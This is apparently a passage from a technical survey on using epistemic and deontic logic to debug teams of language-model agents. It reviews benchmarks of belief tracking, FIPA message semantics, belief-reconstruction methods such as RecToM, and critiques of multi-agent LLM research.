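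Researchers use probes to look for evidence inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe may detect from the activations that the context contains a push notice, even though the next output does not reflect it. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Customers of a closed model cannot do this because they do not have access to its activations.

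The three kinds of evidence can conflict. A deployer may say it is unsure whether anyone has pushed, yet ship every time. A specification that uses B should therefore state which kind of evidence counts.

The debugger can also test whether any standard accessibility relation fits an agent's answers. Each principle of KD45, the usual logic of belief, rules out certain combinations of answers. Each question in the table should go to a separate copy of the agent, since one answer could influence the next.

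| Principle | Questions | Answers that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| K: beliefs combine | Has nobody pushed? If nobody has pushed, is the tested version current? | yes, yes, no |
| D: beliefs are consistent | Has somebody pushed? Has nobody pushed? | yes, yes |
| 4: the agent is right about what it believes | Has nobody pushed? Do you believe that nobody has pushed? | yes, no |
| 5: the agent is right about what it does not believe | Has nobody pushed? Do you believe that nobody has pushed? | cannot tell, yes |

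Because models sample their outputs, the debugger has to repeat each question and compare how often each answer occurs. If violations of the logic's rules are common, no single set of possible worlds reproduces the agent's answers, and a formula with the belief operator B describes an idealised agent instead of the real one.

### The dispute over FIPA's message definitions

Researchers argued about how to establish a program's beliefs long before language models existed. In the 1990s, several groups designed languages in which agents from different makers could exchange messages. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards organisation of companies and universities, defined its message types by the sender's beliefs and intentions. In the version of the standard that FIPA (2002) published, agent i may inform agent j of α only if

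B_i α ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j α ∨ Uif_j α).

Bif_j α means that the recipient j believes either α or ¬α, and Uif_j α means that j leans one way without being certain. So the sender must believe α and must not believe that j already has a view on it. The intended effect is B_j α. Other message types build on this one; accepting a proposal, for example, means informing the recipient that the sender intends the recipient to carry out the proposed action. Most message types are optional, but an agent that supports one must follow its definition.

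Under this definition, a tester breaks the standard if it reports a pass it does not believe, or if it repeats "version 1 passed" for the record when it knows the deployer already believes it.

In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (1999), Wooldridge objected that nobody understood how to attribute mental states such as beliefs and intentions to programs, so nobody could verify that a program followed the definitions. Singh raised the same problem in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* for applications in which agents act independently and different people build them in different ways, because there is no uniform way to determine what those agents believe and intend. In *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages* (2000), Wooldridge stated that a definition should allow an independent observer to determine whether an agent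 conforms to it.

Reading an agent's program does not automatically settle what the agent believes. If an agent's beliefs are whatever appears in a data structure called "beliefs", then most programs have no beliefs, because they have no such structure. Two programs with identical belief structures could also behave quite differently, because the rest of their code differs. The approach works better for agents written in a language that fixes how beliefs affect behaviour. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues define messages for such a language in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, but accept that the attribution problem is unsolved in general.

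Wooldridge's remedy was to replace belief with knowledge as defined in interpreted systems. An agent's local state is its program's current position in the code and the values of its variables. An agent may inform another of φ only if K φ is true, and may ask whether φ only if ¬K φ ∧ ¬K ¬φ is true. An analyst can prove from the programs that every message meets its condition. A test script that sends "version 1 passed" only after the test suite reports success would meet the condition for informing. A language model that writes the same message might not, because it can do so without any test result in its context.

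Other researchers defined messages by the public commitments they create. Saying "version 1 passed" then commits the tester to that claim, whatever it believed, much as an auction bid binds the bidder regardless of intent. An observer can check the commitment against the test records. But a lie and an honest mistake violate the same commitment, although they need different repairs.

Part of the objection to FIPA no longer applies. A company that runs its own agents can save their contexts, restore copies and question them, and with an open-weight model it can also examine the activations. This gives it far more evidence than a message log does. But there is no agreed procedure for deciding from this evidence whether an agent believes something. An outside party, such as a supplier whose agent negotiates with the company's agent, usually sees only the messages, so the objection still applies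 in full there.

Rules for agents should refer to what an agent knew or publicly asserted. "Report a pass only if the test record is in your context" is enforceable, unlike "report a pass only if you believe it". Commitments in ordinary language can also be too ambiguous to check as stated. To check "tests passed", for example, someone must first establish which version the tester meant.

### Reporting someone else's belief

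Most experiments on language models and belief test whether a model can track what somebody else believes, not whether the model itself has beliefs. This ability matters when a model reads a transcript for a debugger or has to predict what another agent knows.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark for the simplest cases, in *Belief in the Machine*. They collected 500 true sentences on ten subjects and wrote a slightly altered, false version of each. They put the 1,000 sentences into 13 kinds of question and gave the 13,000 questions to 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One kind of question has the form "I believe that QR codes were invented in the UK. Do I believe that QR codes were invented in the UK?" The correct answer is always yes, even when the belief is false, as in this example (QR codes were invented in Japan).

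The models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when the user's belief was true and 54.4% of the time when it was false. Accuracy on false beliefs rose to 80.7% when they belonged to a third person, such as James or Mary. The models also applied axiom T (whatever someone knows is true) inconsistently to nested knowledge. If James knows that Mary knows a fact, applying the axiom twice shows that the fact is true.

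These models are now old, but *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) found the same weakness in newer ones. It tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on "believe" and 17 other expressions. With "I believe", accuracy was on average 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The difference was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims.

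The user's stated confidence had a similar effect. The five largest models answered at least 73% of questions correctly when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident. When the user claimed to be 100% confident, the models' accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true claims changed by less than 5 points.

The models' written reasoning suggests that fact-checking caused the errors. In 42.9% of sampled responses, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true, although the question was whether the user believed it. On false claims, those responses were correct 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others. To test this explanation, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction about fact-checking to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on false claims.

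| Expression | No instruction | Must fact-check | May fact-check | Must not fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Forbidding fact-checking adds no information about what the user believes, so the instruction should have made little difference if the models had been unable to separate a belief from a fact. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models confuse two tasks, answering whether a claim is true when asked whether the user believes it.

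This is probably right, but the instruction experiment has a weakness. The correct answer was "yes" in every case, so an instruction that made models more agreeable would also have raised their scores. Changing the order of the options ruled out a preference for the first position, but not a preference for the word "yes". For future work, Nguyen and Salim suggest questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would separate the two explanations. Even without fact-checking, the models got about a fifth of the answers wrong for the first group of expressions and 38% for "vaguely remember", so task confusion may not explain all the errors.

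Their study of attention included a better control. Attention determines how strongly each part of a text influences the model's next output. In nine of the ten models, the claim received significantly more attention before wrong answers than before right ones. Nguyen and Salim then reduced this attention while the models were answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on questions about users' false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. When the question was whether the claim was true, so that "no" was correct, accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. The intervention therefore did more than make the model say yes. It had little or mixed effect in the other nine models, so it is not a general method for reading or correcting how models represent beliefs.

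False beliefs are the important case for a debugger, and these models fail on them most. When asked whether the deployer thinks somebody has pushed, a model reading the deployer's transcript may instead report that somebody has. Explicitly telling the model not to check the facts should help. The debugger should also test the prompt on transcripts with known answers, including some where the answer is no.

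### Working out what others know

KaBLE states the belief in the question. In a team, an agent usually has to infer what its colleagues know from what they have seen and said. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested this with variants of the muddy children puzzle. In one, ten gymnasts each receive a list showing which of the others reached the final. The coach announces that at least one gymnast did, and then asks everyone, in rounds, whether they know their own result. Suppose you see one finalist, and in the first round that finalist was the only one who knew. Your own result follows in three steps:

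1. If you had reached the final, the other finalist would have seen a finalist on the list.
2. The coach's announcement would then have told that gymnast nothing about their own result.
3. But the gymnast did know, so you did not reach the final.

Gabay and colleagues gave nine models 1,400 puzzles, half of them symmetric, meaning that every agent sees all the others. In those puzzles, a short formula gives the answer from a few counts. In the asymmetric half, each agent sees a random selection of the others, and the solver has to eliminate possible worlds one round at a time. A program can do this easily because these puzzles have ten agents, at least eight of whom have the property in question, which leaves only 56 combinations at the start.

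Most of the models did well on the symmetric puzzles, even in four stories written for the study, so they had not simply memorised the classic versions. All of them did much worse on the asymmetric puzzles, where GPT-5 did better with the new stories and GPT-5-nano did better with the classic ones. Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns and have limited ability to reason about knowledge. But the asymmetric puzzles are inherently harder, so the drop could reflect either a missing ability or a longer calculation. The drop still matters for debugging, because agents with different context windows are in an asymmetric situation.

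A logic can describe how agents ought to update their beliefs even if a language model does not usually follow it. Wu and colleagues used dynamic epistemic logic this way in DEL-ToM. They trained a scoring model on logically correct beliefs and used it to choose among a small model's attempts at a question. Across questions of all orders in Hi-ToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 81.0% for Llama3.2-3B and from 75.1% to 84.5% for Qwen3-4B. Choosing the most common answer instead did not improve accuracy as the number of attempts grew. The small models could evidently reason correctly, but not reliably enough for a majority vote to find the correct answers.

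The scoring model may also have learned patterns in the stories, since the training and test stories came from the same generator. With the scoring model's help, the smallest Llama model answered 84.6% of third-order questions correctly but only 46.2% of questions about where the object really was. A system that tracked beliefs properly should do better on the second kind.

Larger models can follow the logic closely if a procedure makes them write down the intermediate states. Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, describe such a procedure, RecToM:

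1. A language model turns each sentence of a story into facts that become true or false.
2. A program uses these facts to record the state of the world after each event.
3. For the first person named in the question, the procedure keeps the states that person observed. Where the person observed nothing, it carries the previous state forward.
4. It builds the next person's view inside the first person's view, and so on. The last view gives the answer.

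The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Hi-ToM and on FanToM, in which people join and leave conversations.

| Model | Hi-ToM, step-by-step prompt | Hi-ToM, RecToM | FanToM, step-by-step prompt | FanToM, RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.75 | 100.00 | 87.96 | 97.53 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.25 | 98.50 | 83.02 | 91.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.50 | 100.00 | 81.48 | 89.81 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 76.00 | 99.50 | 68.83 | 86.11 |

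Accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by at most 1.5 points when Lei and colleagues let the language model update the states itself, and by 4.25 to 11.25 points when they removed the written states. The written record therefore contributed more to accuracy than the program that maintained it. With GPT-5.4, the method used about 6,600 tokens per Hi-ToM question, compared with 600 for the ordinary prompt.

Lei and colleagues prove that the beliefs RecToM constructs satisfy KD45. The proof covers the procedure, not the language model's own beliefs. The construction is also stricter than KD45 requires. It represents each person's view as a single state and treats any fact missing from that state as false, so for any φ, everyone in the model believes either φ or ¬φ. RecToM can represent the deployer that assumes nobody has pushed, but not one that considers w1, w2 and w3 all possible. A debugger therefore could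 not use it to tell whether an agent was mistaken or merely unsure, because it would classify every agent as either mistaken or right.

### Turning text into formulas

Before a program can evaluate a formula, a person or a language model has to extract the events, observers and rules from ordinary language. Any mistakes a language model makes in this step carry over into the result, however reliable the program is.

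RecToM gives a rough measure of these mistakes. Lei and colleagues attribute its few errors on Hi-ToM, and most of its errors on FanToM, to the language model misreading the text. The error rates were at most 1.5% on Hi-ToM's regular stories and 2.5% to 13.9% on FanToM's conversations. These rates include only wrong answers, so they leave out any misreading that didn't affect the answer.

A typical mistake in FanToM was to assume that someone who joined a conversation near its end had heard all of it. In the deployment example, the same mistake would be to assume that the deployer had seen a push notice posted before it joined the channel. Where delivery records exist, they show who received what, so the language model only has to handle the parts that require reading.

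Rules bring a different problem, because "must" does not always correspond to the obligation operator O. For example, "the build must have finished by now" expresses a conclusion and imposes no duty. A rule can also state a duty without any such word, as in "Releases wait for the reviewer's approval". To test whether language models can tell the difference, Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took sentences from one dataset about duties and another about everyday situations. They asked models whether each sentence expressed an obligation, with and without an added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to".

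| GPT-4o's judgement | Everyday situations | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as an obligation, without the added word | 2% | 6% |
| Classified as an obligation, with the added word | 98% | 99% |
| Classified as an obligation, with a negated word such as "must not" | 98% | 89% |

On average, the models classified 86% of everyday sentences with "must" as obligations, 83% with "ought", 79% with "should" and 64% with "have to".

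People may well read a sentence with "must" as an obligation too, so Park and colleagues also collected human ratings from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear one). Everyday sentences with a word such as "must" added received an average of 3.33 from people and 4.90 from GPT-4o. Duties stated without such a word received 3.11 from people and only 0.30 from GPT-4o. The model therefore added duties that people found doubtful and missed duties that people recognised. Missing a duty is more dangerous for a release policy, because a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is absent from the formulas. GPT-4o is an old model, and these results may not apply to current ones. Park and colleagues propose giving the model worked examples that explain why a sentence does or does not express an obligation.

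Translation into temporal formulas may now be more reliable, since all the workflows in Bollig's small trial were correct once the coding agent had tested them. A debugger can also test knowledge formulas by trying each translation on runs whose correct verdict is known. For example, a translation of the rule "ship only what you know to pass" should reject the lucky release in w3. If it accepts that release, the translator has probably written s → p (if the deployer ships, the version passes) and left out the K.

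### Whether these teams are multi-agent systems

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, argue that much of the research on teams of language models borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent systems without the substance. Their argument has four parts:

- **Social behaviour.** Developers train language models to answer users, not to cooperate or compete with one another. A script or a coordinating program produces most of the interaction, and some "teams" amount to a majority vote among copies.
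- **Environment.** Designers assume that every agent is a language model and that text can represent everything. Language models also tend to mix up what they know with what other agents know.
- **Coordination and communication.** Most teams take turns or work in parallel, whereas real agents act at unpredictable times. The researchers found only 22 works that model or discuss such asynchronous interaction, in a field where one reading list has more than 1,400 articles. They also consider natural language an expensive and ambiguous medium for routine messages.
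- **Emergent behaviour.** Of more than 60 papers that mention behaviour emerging from interaction, only a few define a way to measure it.

They recommend training models to interact, making systems asynchronous by default, and using structured messages where possible. They also suggest combining language models with formal planners, so that the models interpret incomplete instructions and the planners guarantee the result.

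The best reply, which La Malfa and colleagues consider, is that useful teams of agents don't need any of this. A coordinating program with fixed steps can manage complex work, and many practical tasks don't require an open environment with unpredictable participants. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have built their frameworks on that principle. Natural language is also flexible, and other researchers have found ways to use fewer tokens. One method cut the number by 28% to 73%, although it requires expensive training that doesn't transfer between tasks.

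For debugging, the reply answers the first criticism. The definition of knowledge does not require agents to be social or autonomous, and it is useful whenever different parts of the system have different information. If the coordinating program copies every message into every agent's context, their local states hold the same information. A single accessibility relation then describes what they all know, and formulas about what one agent knows about another add nothing. An analyst should check for this before building a model with several agents.

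The reply is weaker against the criticism about coordination and communication. The deployer failed because a push could happen between a test and a release, and because "tests passed" did not name a version. A fixed sequence of steps would prevent the first problem only if it also controlled the builder. A structured message with a version field would prevent the second, however capable the models are.

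### What researchers have tested

The experiments on modal debugging differ in where the failures came from and what the formulas expressed. The table also includes studies that examined teams' own failures without using modal logic, because they show which part is missing.

| Study | Source of the failures | Formulas evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Sulc, warehouse and drones | simulated faults and a simulated attacker | knowledge and belief |
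| Sulc, code review | Python functions with known bugs, judged mostly by language models | possible explanations of each report |
| Sulc and Naddour, budget negotiation | a saboteur planted among language-model agents | trust and consistency |
| Kekatos and colleagues | published logs of attacks on single agents | temporal rules |
| Elkoussy and Perez | single agents' own breaches of procedure | temporal rules |
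| Ma and colleagues; Luan and colleagues | teams' own failures | none |
| Pitre and colleagues; Shekkizhar and colleagues | teams' own failures | none |

None of these studies evaluated a formula about knowledge or belief on a failure that a team of language-model agents had produced on its own. The budget negotiation came closest in the agents it used, but the classifier did as well without the modal layer. Elkoussy and Perez used the most relevant formulas, because their rule that tool results must support every answer approximates a requirement that the agent know its answer is correct. But they applied the rule to individual agents, so it did not cover what one agent knew about another.

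A direct test could start from recorded failures like those Luan and colleagues collected. Two analysts who didn't know which repair had worked would separately write the formulas for each run, and their agreement would show whether the method gives stable results. A language-model judge would receive the same logs and context records, so better data could not explain any advantage of the formulas. Researchers would then use each method to propose a change at a particular step, rerun the system with each change and with none, and count how many failures each method repaired.
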